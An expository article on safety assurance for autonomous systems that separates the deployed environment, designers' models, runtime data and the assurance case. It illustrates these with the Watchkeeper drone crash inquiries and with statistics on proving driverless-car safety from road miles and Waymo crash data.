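# Layered Safety Assurance: the Deployed Environment, the Modelled Environment, Runtime Data and the Assurance Case

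## The four layers and why safety engineers separate them

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a system is safe enough to use and establishing how much confidence that conclusion deserves. It developed around aircraft, nuclear plants, chemical works and other systems whose failure can kill. Autonomous systems, which make decisions without direct human control, are harder to assure. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Safety of Autonomy* that some of these systems have long had good safety records. One example is the driverless trains of London's Docklands Light Railway, where physical barriers keep people off the track and a signalling system controls the traffic. A driverless car on a city street lacks these protections. Its surroundings keep changing and are partly out of its view, nobody can write down everything it should do, and much of its software has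 learned from examples what engineers used to specify.

In *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, published five years earlier, the York safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli (2019) distinguished four things that people easily confuse when they judge such a system: the place where it operates, the designers' models of that place, the data it produces in use, and the argument that it is safe.

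### A car and a pedestrian crossing

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to injury or death. For a self-driving car in a town, one hazard is that the car is heading for somebody on a pedestrian crossing and not slowing down. Nobody is hurt yet, and the person may still jump clear. Low sun in the camera may have caused the hazard, but safety engineers list causes separately. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Halving the car's speed lowers both, since the car needs less road to stop and hits less hard if it fails to.

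The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which designers intend a driving system to work. For this car, it might be streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight, without snow. BSI's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a vocabulary from the British standards body, separately defines the *target operational domain* as the real-world conditions that the system may meet during its deployment. According to a note, some of these may lie outside the ODD. The *current operational domain* is the set of conditions around the vehicle at this moment. If it snows in the town twice a winter, the target domain is wider than the ODD, and someone has to decide what the car should do when it snows.

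*Ground truth* is what was actually there or actually happened. If the car's software reports an empty crossing while a woman with a pushchair is standing on it, the ground truth is that she is there. Ground truth is often hard to establish in service, because the car's own sensors may provide the only evidence.

The last layer is the *assurance case*, which engineers call a *safety case* when the claim is about safety. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, adopt a common definition: a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A folder of brake tests becomes an assurance case only when somebody explains why those tests, together with the results from the pedestrian detector, justify the claim that the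 car will stop, and on what assumptions (for example, that people cross on foot at walking pace). Because the definition ties the case to a given operating environment, a case for a car in a dry, flat suburb does not carry over to a hilly town with fog.

The method is much older than self-driving cars. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965 and that it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

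### The four elements and the traffic between them

McDermid, Jia and Habli called their four elements the real world, the world as imagined, the world as observed and the safety case. Plainer names make it easier to tell what belongs in each layer.

| York's name | Plainer name | For the car |
|---|---|---|
| Real world | Deployed environment | The town, its weather, the people who cross, and the car as it actually behaves among them |
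| World as imagined | Modelled environment | The ODD, the analysis of hazards, the simulated crossings, the pictures that trained the detector |
| World as observed | Runtime data | Camera frames, detections and predictions, brake logs, operators' reports, and the analysis of all these |
| Safety case | Assurance case | The argument that the car is safe enough to drive in this town |

Engineers also use "layers of protection" to mean successive barriers, such as an automatic brake, then a safety driver who can brake, then a bonnet shaped to soften the impact. If one fails, the next may still prevent or reduce harm. York's elements are layers in a different sense, because they are the system in use and three kinds of description and evidence about it, and they do not back each other up. A mistake in the modelled environment carries over into the assurance case unless somebody notices it.

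Before release there is little or no operating experience, so the first assurance case has to rest mainly on models. *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), a sister paper about hospitals, sets out the steps. Analysts begin with a normative model, which describes how the work is supposed to go. They search it for hazards, work out the possible causes and effects of each, and estimate risk from severity and likelihood. This produces a second model, of how the work can fail, which the first safety case draws on.

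Once the system is in use and producing data, analysts can define variables for the hazards, causes and effects that the experts listed, and check whether the expected links appear in the data. They may also find factors that nobody listed. Jia and colleagues use machine learning for this, as the 2019 paper proposed. The analysts then reconcile the findings with the original analysis and revise the safety case.

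Suppose the car's analysts had assumed that people step onto a crossing at walking pace, but six months of logs show that people run onto one crossing beside a tram stop. The engineers can correct the model and slow the car down there, or ask for better data, perhaps from a camera on the tram stop. The town can also move the crossing, which changes the deployed environment itself. Jia and colleagues want this checking and correction to run continuously, because practice keeps evolving and the gaps never close completely.

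Runtime data need a layer of their own because they can misrepresent the deployed environment. If the detector missed the woman with the pushchair and she got out of the way, the log would show an empty crossing and an uneventful drive. That record would be consistent with the hazard analysis, which rated a missed pedestrian as very unlikely, but both would be wrong. An engineer who treated the log as an accurate record of the town would count the trip as evidence of safety. Jia and colleagues make the general point that the value of the analysis depends on how good the data are.

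The car also carries its own model, which is easy to confuse with the designers' models. The 2024 article by McDermid and colleagues describes an autonomous system as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensing yields measured properties, such as air pressure from a barometer. Understanding yields derived properties, such as altitude, which the system calculates from the pressure after correcting for the weather. The measured and derived properties together make up the system's *world model*. This model counts as runtime data because the system builds it while operating, and it can be wrong even when all the designers' documents are correct.

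### Work as imagined and work as done

The framework comes from the study of human work. The York authors take the distinction between *work as imagined* and *work as done* from Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher at the University of Southern Denmark. In *Can we ever imagine how work is done?*, Hollnagel (2017) defines work as imagined as the assumptions, explicit or not, that people have about how work should go. Work as done is how somebody actually does it, in one case or routinely. Hollnagel traces the idea to French ergonomics and to a 1955 book by Ombredane and Faverge.

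Managers have long taken the imagined version as the correct one. In the time-and-motion studies of scientific management, Hollnagel writes, actual practice figured as a less effective way of doing the job. Hollnagel thinks the question of which version is right misleads. Nobody can prescribe work exactly, because any prescription presupposes a "World-as-Imagined", the conditions that are supposed to hold when the work begins. In a chip factory somebody can enforce such conditions at great cost. In air traffic control nobody can. (York's phrase "world as imagined" was thus already in print two years before the York paper, and so was "World-as-Is".)

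People who plan their own day are there when the plan fails, so they soon notice and adjust. When people plan for others, the information they get is late, incomplete and partly outdated, and they have little chance to correct their mistakes. The designers of an autonomous car are an extreme example of people planning for others. They specify how the car should handle a crossing years before it arrives there, and some of them will never visit the town.

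The differences between York's version and Hollnagel's are clearest in the hospital paper. York's real world is wider than Hollnagel's work as done because it includes technology and the physical setting as well as what people do. Its imagined layer includes a formal safety analysis as well as the plans. York also adds the observed layer and uses a safety case to bring the other layers together. Jia and colleagues present the combination as a way to apply Safety-II, Hollnagel's term for the study of why things usually go right, without giving up Safety-I, the older search for what goes wrong.

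Jia and colleagues at York disagree with Hollnagel about the difference between plan and practice, though they do not dwell on it. Hollnagel would try to understand what shapes the work and keep its variation within acceptable limits, rather than force practice to match the plan or rewrite the plan to match practice. He considers the difference useful information. Jia and colleagues agree that neither plan nor practice is an absolute reference, but they want the difference to be as small as possible.

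The safety case probably explains this. If its argument assumes that people walk onto crossings, then people who run onto them undermine its conclusion, even if engineers can learn from them. Still, many differences are harmless, such as when a car brakes more gently than the simulator predicted but stops in time. So it makes sense to reserve *gap* for a difference between two layers that can make a safety claim wrong, and to focus on those differences.

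### The assumption under attack

The York authors developed their framework to challenge the assumption, common in safety practice, that engineers can assess safety before release and that the assessment then stays valid. They had reason to doubt this because the British Army's Watchkeeper drone had suffered accidents with causes very different from those in the initial safety analysis.

Jia and colleagues grant that predictions can be accurate when engineers build a system from components with a long service history and run it in a highly controlled setting. Outside such settings, predictions have a poor record. They cite a review by Rae and co-workers, which found that quantitative risk assessments are rarely accurate even for purely technical systems.

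Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) explain the reasoning behind the traditional view in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a talk from NASA's Ames Research Center. On this view, the purpose of the case is to establish enough confidence to approve a system for service. Its argument should not need frequent updates, and if operation forces one, the argument was invalid to begin with. Every revision is therefore an admission of error, which is unlikely to encourage anyone to look for reasons to revise.

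But an argument can be sound on the day of approval and fail later. Denney and colleagues note that systems typically change in operation, as the car would with a software update. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) assumes that the environment of a safety-critical autonomous system also changes throughout the system's life. When electric scooters arrive in the town, an assumption about walking pace that was true at release becomes false, even though the car has not changed.

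The assumption that a system can be assessed once and for all looks more like a habit that paperwork encouraged than a doctrine of the safety profession. Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case is a through-life document, kept from the start of development to decommissioning, and they recall that Tim Kelly was already complaining in 2008 about safety cases that end up as "shelf-ware". Standards also called for safety cases to be revised, but according to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, they gave little advice on how to do it. Requirements, argument, evidence and design information depend on one another, so a single change can affect the whole case, and poorly structured documents make its effects hard to trace.

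Separating the layers also carries a risk. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) attributes fragmented, hard-to-maintain arguments to the common practice of keeping development evidence and runtime evidence apart. York's proposal avoids this only if the fourth layer, the assurance case, brings the models and the runtime data together in a single argument, while keeping them distinguishable so that one can correct the other.

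### From a sketch to guidance

The layered approach was still a proposal in 2019, when McDermid and colleagues published their paper with "towards" in its title. In 2021, Jia and colleagues applied the hospital version to medication errors around chest surgery.

York's later work is much more concrete. Its AMLAS guidance covers components built with machine learning, while SACE, first issued in July 2022, covers the autonomous system as a whole. SACE divides the safety argument into one claim for operation inside the defined operating context and another for operation outside it, whether a human has taken over or the system has strayed. It also calls for evidence that the operating context is defined well enough, so engineers have to justify the modelled environment too. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) then sets out a whole-system argument (BIG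 stands for balanced, integrated and grounded). In the announcement by York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, McDermid called it a step in integrating SACE and AMLAS.

Most of this detail concerns the path from models to the first assurance case, with less on the return path from operating data to the case. The overview diagram in the 2024 article includes an arrow marked "Monitor and Update", and the article lists keeping an autonomous system safe through life among the issues still to consider. The top claim in SACE is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Yet in the July 2026 edition, Hawkins and colleagues still limit the guidance to activities before deployment and exclude managing safety in operation.

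## The Watchkeeper drone losses, layer by layer

Thales UK developed the Watchkeeper surveillance drone for the British Army. It has a wingspan of eleven metres and weighs up to 500 kg. A crew in a ground station tells it where to go, and the onboard computer works the throttle and control surfaces. Five crashed between October 2014 and June 2018. McDermid, Jia and Habli, whose framework grew out of these accidents, wrote in 2019 that the losses far exceeded the predicted rate, but their source was a private communication, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. The official inquiry reports are public and detailed enough to compare the engineers' assumptions and the data with the actual aircraft.

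The main case is WK043, which crashed into Cardigan Bay on 24 March 2017. Its flight computer is still on the seabed, so the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) is based on the data that the aircraft had sent to the ground, the crew's voice recordings and the paperwork.

### Twenty minutes in the air

The flight computer had two identical halves, Side A and Side B. Side A normally flew the aircraft, while Side B received the same sensor readings and shadowed Side A. A monitor circuit watched both and would hand control to Side B if Side A failed. If both failed, a simpler backup would try to hold the aircraft straight and level until the computer reset.

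WK043 took off from West Wales Airport on a training flight. Two Royal Artillery soldiers sat at the controls, with an instructor and an aircraft commander from the contractors behind them.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:12 | The operator of the pre-flight test equipment reads out two fault codes, 644 and 649. One of the soldiers acknowledges them and the instructor calls them normal. |
| 10:36 | Take-off |
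| 10:47 | The first cautions about throttle position and engine speed appear. The crew sends the aircraft out over the sea. |
| 10:53 | The commander asks for a senior engineer. |
| 10:55 | The crew makes an urgency call. Control passes from Side A to Side B. |
| 10:56 | The aircraft rolls and spirals down, and the crew loses contact. |

The crew received 21 warnings and cautions in the nine minutes from 10:47. Three recurring cautions about throttle position and engine speed accounted for 13 of them. The Defence Safety Authority reports that cautions cleared themselves 1 to 20 seconds after appearing, often returning soon afterwards, but does not say how many did so. The crew thought the engine was failing. In the panel's view, nothing they could have done in flight would have prevented the crash.

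### The backup that was still on the ground

Side B needed a command to change from standby, its mode on the ground, to take-off. That command came over two radio data links, one wide-band and one narrow-band. Code 644 meant that one side of the computer had no connection to the wide-band link, and code 649 meant the same for the narrow-band link. Side B worked normally if only one code was present, because the command still arrived by the other link. If both were present, no command arrived and Side B stayed in standby for the whole flight.

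Side B was therefore set up for a parked aircraft when it took over WK043, and it sent no commands to hold the aircraft level. One of the last warnings was for a stuck throttle, because the engine was turning at about 6,000 rpm while Side B was set up for an idling engine.

The monitor could not have prevented this. Each side sent it a regular "stay alive" signal, which carried no information about flight mode. Because Side B was still running, the monitor did not trigger the straight-and-level backup. If Side B had failed completely, the backup should at least have had a chance to act.

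The reason Side A dropped out is less certain. The panel found no sign of any of the four faults that the designers had intended to trigger a switch. It concluded that, "on the balance of probabilities", the cause was a failed fuse or capacitor.

### Either code, or both

The engineers had known about the codes for four years. Maintainers first reported code 644 in March 2013. That August, a new procedure in the electronic maintenance manual required technicians to replace the flight computer and the unit that carried the data links if the two codes persisted. In June 2014, however, the official reply to the original fault report said that the fault would clear once Side B became the active side, and that it was acceptable to ignore either code if it was still there at the end of the pre-flight tests.

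The reply did not mention both codes appearing at once. People at the airport assumed it covered that case too, and the advice then spread by word of mouth. In mid-2016 a training manager rang the contractor's system engineers to ask what the codes meant, and they again said the codes were acceptable. The manager told the instructors, who told their students, and both soldiers on the WK043 crew had written the advice in their notebooks. When the panel found the 2013 replacement procedure, staff at both contractors were surprised that it existed.

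So the modelled environment contained two incompatible instructions, and people followed the easier one. It also contained a more basic mistake, the assumption that Side B shadowed Side A in every respect. This was true of the sensor readings, but the flight mode depended on a connection that could be missing.

Responsibility was equally unclear on the morning of the flight. The test operator believed that the crew had a list of acceptable codes, the crew thought the codes were acceptable, and neither thought they were the ones accepting the risk.

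### What the data contained

The panel analysed 96 flights from West Wales between January 2015 and the accident, and found that 45 had gone ahead with one or both codes. Full flight data existed for 80 flights, of which 39 had at least one code. Side B had been in standby on 25 of those 39, so nearly a third of the flights with full data had taken place without a working backup computer. WK043 had already shown both codes 11 times in less than six weeks.

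As long as Side A kept running, the missing backup made no difference to how the aircraft flew. Anyone who judged the codes by the number of safe landings would have concluded that they were harmless, and would have become more confident of this with every flight.

Yet the evidence was in the records, including those of Flight 607, an earlier flight by WK043 with both codes. The two sides logged identical altitudes, but Side A's flight mode changed and Side B's did not. Nobody had been looking for such a pattern. The Defence Safety Authority also found that maintainers had formally reported only a small portion of the flights with codes, so the engineers who had closed the problem in December 2015 had little reason to reopen it.

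During the last flight, the data pointed to the wrong fault. The reported engine speed jumped between 0 and 12,000 rpm within milliseconds, which is physically impossible. On other flights, the two sides of the computer had recorded different numbers of spikes, although both should have received the same signal. The panel concluded that the readings did not reflect what the engine was doing.

Other records could not settle the matter. The recorded fuel flow matched the engine speed only because the ground station calculated it from the engine speed. The recorded throttle angle stayed at exactly 0.923 for the whole flight because of a known recording defect.

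The false spikes had occurred on 27 of WK043's 32 flights and were getting worse. Most were too small to trigger a caution, which required a reading above 9,000 or below 2,000 rpm, so nobody investigated. The panel found no link between the spikes and the switch to Side B. None of the cautions before the switch concerned the important fact, which was Side B's mode.

### What the safety assessment claimed

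The panel reviewed the drone's equipment safety assessment, which was part of its overall safety case. The version they describe is for the older build of Watchkeeper. WK043 was a newer build that did not yet have its military release and was flying under a test permit, but the problem with the codes affected both builds.

The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the drone said in the assessment that it believed "with a high confidence" that its reviews had identified all the hazards. One hazard was failure of the flight computer, and the safeguards against it were Side B, the straight-and-level backup and pre-flight testing. Another was an attempt to take off in an aircraft unfit to fly. To prevent that, the team relied on built-in tests and checks by trained staff.

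These entries qualify the York paper's statement that the accidents had causes very different from those in the initial safety analysis. For WK043, the analysts listed the right hazards and sensible safeguards but missed how the safeguards could fail together. The missing data links disabled Side B, the monitor could not detect this, and the staff had learned to disregard the test result that revealed it. The assessment did not consider a take-off with only one side of the computer working, mention the two codes, or explain that the monitor could not detect flight mode. The Defence Safety Authority criticised the assessment for concentrating on the integrity of individual units and their software, with limited evidence that anyone understood how the units interacted.

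The inquiry report does not give the failure probabilities behind the assessment, or any predicted rate of loss, so it cannot confirm York's private communication. Invented numbers can still show how a prediction might go badly wrong. Suppose that each side of the computer is out of action on one flight in 1,000, independently of the other. Both would then be out on the same flight once in a million flights. But if Side B is in standby on 25 flights out of 80, the chance is 1/1,000 × 25/80, or about one in 3,200. The risk is some 300 times higher, although Side A is exactly as reliable as before. (West Wales was mainly a test site, and the share of flights in standby may have been lower elsewhere.)

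The panel used James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model to present the accident. In this model, an accident happens when the holes in successive defences line up. York's layers help explain why so many people kept believing the defences were in place.

### WK042 and the airspeed probes

Seven weeks earlier another Watchkeeper, WK042, had crashed into the same bay. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2018), it had about 33 hours on an airframe meant to last 6,000. Thales was flying it in search of icing conditions to test a de-icing system.

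Two probes on the aircraft measured air pressure, which the computer used to calculate airspeed. The computer compared the measurements with each other and with its own estimates, disqualified any that looked wrong and averaged the rest. If it disqualified all four pressure sensors used for airspeed, it went back to averaging all four. The panel noted that the aircraft might then pitch up and down uncontrollably.

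The first caution about these sensors came during the climb, at 10:39, and cleared after 14 seconds. More followed during the descent. From about 11:05 the aircraft pitched up and down about every 27 seconds, and in ten minutes it made 33 automatic manoeuvres intended to keep it within safe flying limits. It accepted no commands from the ground during these manoeuvres. At 11:15 it went out of control and fell into the sea.

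The designers' engineers first suspected that a gust had damaged the tail, because the recorded wind had changed direction sharply and risen from 37 to 53 knots within 27 seconds. But the aircraft had no separate instrument for wind. It calculated the wind from its groundspeed, airspeed and several angles, so a false airspeed would also have produced a false wind reading. The aircraft's commander, who had only the warnings as evidence, suspected that both probes were blocked.

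That was closer to the eventual explanation, moisture in the probes. In its later report on WK043, the Defence Safety Authority attributed the loss of WK042 to two failures of understanding. People had not realised the implications of the airspeed probe having no drain holes, and they had not understood the logic the computer used to disqualify sensors. The designers therefore misunderstood both the probe's behaviour in damp air and their own software. Because the software was there to check the data, the second mistake made the first harder to detect.

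### Three themes, and how far the example goes

Lieutenant General Felton, then head of the Defence Safety Authority, drew three themes from the crashes:

- The ministry and the design organisation in the UK did not fully understand the system or how its parts fitted together.
- They needed to collect and analyse data better, and the aircraft needed a flight recorder that would survive a crash.
- Crews and engineers had too much to cope with. The Watchkeeper's emergency and checklist cards ran to 265 pages, against 80 for the Army's Wildcat helicopter.

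The first theme also fits the two earliest accidents, in October 2014 and November 2015. Both aircraft crashed on landing after their crews engaged the Master Override function without knowing enough about its effects. The third theme fits York's four layers less neatly, because information can be correct, recorded and displayed but still be useless to a crew that gets 21 alerts in nine minutes.

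Watchkeeper used no machine learning. Engineers had specified its functions and programmed its responses, and the panel could trace the missing take-off command along a wiring diagram. Gaps between the layers can therefore occur in conventional software. The accidents are not evidence of how learned components fail, although the cause of a failure would probably be harder to find in a system without such a diagram.

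Hindsight also makes the two codes look like a clearer warning than they were. An engineer at West Wales deciding what to investigate on WK043 in early March 2017 would have seen worsening engine readings and two familiar codes that the manufacturer had called acceptable. Most engineers would probably have started with the engine. But this is only a partial excuse, because the instruction to replace the parts had been in the maintenance manual since 2013.

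## The deployed environment: what operating experience can prove

Watchkeeper's 25 safe landings without a working backup computer would have ruled out only loss rates above about 11% per flight, at the usual 95% confidence. The same arithmetic determines which safety claims driverless cars can support with the hundreds of millions of miles they have now covered.

### Why nobody can write the environment down

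Designers can limit where and when a car should drive, but they cannot list everything that can happen within those limits. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) uses *semantic gap* to mean the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. It traces the gap to unpredictable surroundings, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from a person who understood the context to a machine that does not. The gap is much smaller for some tasks than for others. Reading speed-limit signs, for example, is easier to assure than recognising pedestrians in a city.

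The environment also changes, which is one reason Burton and McDermid call historical data an unreliable indicator of future risk. Some of the change is a response to the system. Pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always stop may start to step out in front of them, and data collected before the cars arrived would not show this behaviour.

A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the system and starts hazardous behaviour, such as low sun shining into a camera. ISO 21448 is the car industry's standard for hazards caused by limited performance rather than broken parts. It requires developers to look for triggering conditions, deal with the ones they find, and argue that the unknown remainder is acceptably unlikely to cause harm. Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for that remainder.

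A hypothetical example shows why the remainder matters. Suppose there are 1,000 triggering conditions, each occurring on average once in 100 million km. A fleet that drives 10 million km will meet about 95 of them. If the engineers fix all 95 perfectly, about 905 remain, and the car is only about 10% less likely to meet an unfixed condition.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance of a failure in any one kilometre, and assume for now that the kilometres are independent. The chance of driving *n* kilometres without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less and the car has no failures in *n* kilometres, testers can reject a failure rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so *n* must be at least about 3/*p*.

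Demonstrating a target of one collision per 3.85 million km therefore takes about 11.5 million km without a collision. More severe harms are rarer, so demonstrating a target for them takes more driving. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) cites official German figures of 19,980 crashes with severe or fatal injuries in 252.8 billion km of motorway driving in 2019, or one per 12.7 million km. For fatal crashes in Germany, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses one per 250 million km. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, reports 1.20 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2024.

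| Harm | Rate to beat | Distance with no failure | Distance with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision (illustrative target) | 1 per 3.85 million km | 11.5 million km | 18.3 million km |
| Severe or fatal crash, German motorways | 1 per 12.7 million km | 38 million km | 60 million km |
| Fatal crash, Germany | 1 per 250 million km | 749 million km | 1,186 million km |
| Death, United States | 1 per 83 million miles | 250 million miles | 395 million miles |

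The last column shows how a single failure increases the distance required. The chance that a car exactly at the limit has *at most one* failure must be 5% or less, which takes about 4.74/*p*, or 58% more driving than a test with no failures. A second failure raises the distance to 6.3/*p*. Testers also have to choose the distance beforehand. If they plan for 3/*p*, have a crash, and then extend the test to 4.74/*p*, a car exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

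The 95% means that a car exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in 20. It is easy to misread as the probability that the car is safe enough. Even a car that fails half as often as the target allows has only a 22% chance of completing the distance without a failure.

People have made this calculation since the early days of the industry. According to *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020), Bryant Walker Smith calculated that a car would have to drive 725,000 miles without a crash to show that it crashes less often than a human driver, or 300 million miles if only fatal crashes count. Smith used 99% confidence, so the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

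### Extreme targets and prior belief

Computer scientists had met the same problem in aircraft software. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that testing could not demonstrate the target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a related result that year. If an assessor starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible and then sees *t* hours without failure, the chance of another *s* hours without failure is *t*/(*t* + *s*). On that assumption, a system that has run for a year without failure has a 50% chance of getting through the next year.

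Targets for road vehicles are less demanding but still hard to demonstrate. Burton and McDermid mention 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour in connection with EU rules on automated driving. Demonstrating that rate takes 30 million hours of driving without a hazardous event, equivalent to 1,000 cars driving day and night for nearly three and a half years.

Littlewood and Strigini's assessor knew nothing about the system beforehand, whereas real assessors have seen the design, the analysis and the test results. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, include this knowledge by using *conservative Bayesian inference*. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can honestly supply one, and a prior chosen for convenience may introduce unintended optimism. Conservative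 Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal. It then considers every prior consistent with that belief and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

For a clean record the worst case is simple. Call the engineering goal *ε*, the claimed rate *p*, and the prior confidence in the goal *θ*. The least favourable prior puts probability *θ* exactly at *ε* and everything else just above *p*. After *n* clean miles, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is

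*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

With a goal ten times stricter than the claim, the driving needed for 95% confidence is as follows.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean distance needed | For the US death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3/*p* | 273 million miles |
| 80% | 1.7/*p* | 144 million miles |
| 90% | 0.83/*p* | 69 million miles |
| 95% | none | none |

So a well-founded belief can save most of the driving, but a weak one saves nothing (at 50% the conservative method requires slightly more than the rule of three). The approach is weakest in the last row, where an assessor who is already 95% confident needs no road test and the whole claim rests on whatever produced that confidence. Such confidence can be misplaced, as the "high confidence" of Watchkeeper's safety team was. Clean miles cannot make up for a prior that came from a faulty hazard analysis.

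Crashes make the method more demanding. If the partial belief allows a failure rate of zero, the worst-case prior can place all of *θ* at zero. The first crash then rules out that rate and eliminates the assessor's confidence. To avoid this, assessors set a lower limit on the rate, which *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) justifies by the chance of mechanical failure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) develops the approach further and retains the older conclusion that, for some systems, failure-free testing alone would take infeasibly long.

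### What the largest driverless fleet has shown

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not mileage. Only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so nobody outside the other companies can know how often their cars crash, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company by comparing the mix of crash types. This can show that intersection crashes make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, but not which group crashes more often.

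The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that were not crashes, were not on public roads or did not involve the automation left 736. The researchers then read the descriptions and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of these crashes to the police. Waymo cars without a human driver accounted for 64 of the 159, over about 50 million miles.

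Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles, and Waymo had 1.28. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with nonfatal injuries, it is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The intervals widen quickly as crashes get rarer. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, which gives a ratio of 1.19 and an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. Those data are consistent with a cyclist crash rate anywhere from 62% below that of human drivers to nearly four times as high.

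Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas to the end of June 2026. In a blog post, Waymo (2026) put the total at just over 220 million at the end of March, so the fleet now drives about as far in three months as it did in the whole IIHS study. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation on Waymo's crashes, with the human benchmark treated as exact.

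| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |

Differences this large are not due to chance. The data establish that this fleet has injury crashes, including serious ones, less often than the average human driver on surface streets in these areas. They also remove most of the doubt about cyclists that the smaller study left.

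Breaking the totals down by area or crash type makes the results uncertain again. Waymo lists "-100%" for serious injuries in the Atlanta area, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, so a fleet with the same crash rate would have had none about 15% of the time. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against 13 expected, a difference that is not statistically significant.

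It is still unclear whether Waymo has fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found none in Waymo's 50 million miles, but they would have expected only 1.1 at the human rate, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none one time in three. Over 271 million miles, the same human rate gives about six, though this estimate is rough because the rate includes faster roads than Waymo mostly uses. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has too few miles for a significant result. The evidence would range from strong to inconclusive, depending on how many of its three crashes in the "serious injury or worse" category were fatal.

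Lower crash rates also do not establish whether a car is safe enough, as Teoh and colleagues say. Waymo agrees, and describes its crash data as a check after deployment on a decision it makes beforehand in its safety case. Waymo had to put cars on public roads to collect these data, so the data could not have justified the initial deployment.

### Testing the assumptions

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* states that testing supports a reliability claim only if it uses the same version of the software. Waymo's totals combine every release since driverless service began. The company replies that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that researchers routinely pool products when they study the effect of a safety technology. That is reasonable if the question is what the fleet has done so far. For the version on the road today it leaves a problem. If a release stayed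 in service for three months, it would cover about 50 million miles, over which human drivers would have about 11 serious crashes and one fatal one. A rise in serious crashes to the human level would probably show up, while a rise in deaths would not. (How to approve a changed system is a question for the assurance case.)

Zhao and colleagues tried to account for the changes by fitting reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's *disengagements*, the occasions when a test driver took over. These models estimate how fast failures decline as developers fix faults. The researchers found the models potentially valuable for planning tests, provided someone keeps checking and recalibrating the predictions. But a takeover is much milder than a crash, and a trend in takeovers may not hold for crashes.

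Some failures are unrelated to the software version. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's 45 most serious crashes over several months in 2025 and judged that the crash most clearly the company's fault was one in which a wheel came off.

The human crash rate used as a benchmark depends on the mix of roads driven. Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's early driving in San Francisco was in areas with a lower human crash rate than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars moved into denser districts, and the human benchmark for their routes rose to more than 30% above the average. Waymo therefore weights its benchmark by where its cars drive.

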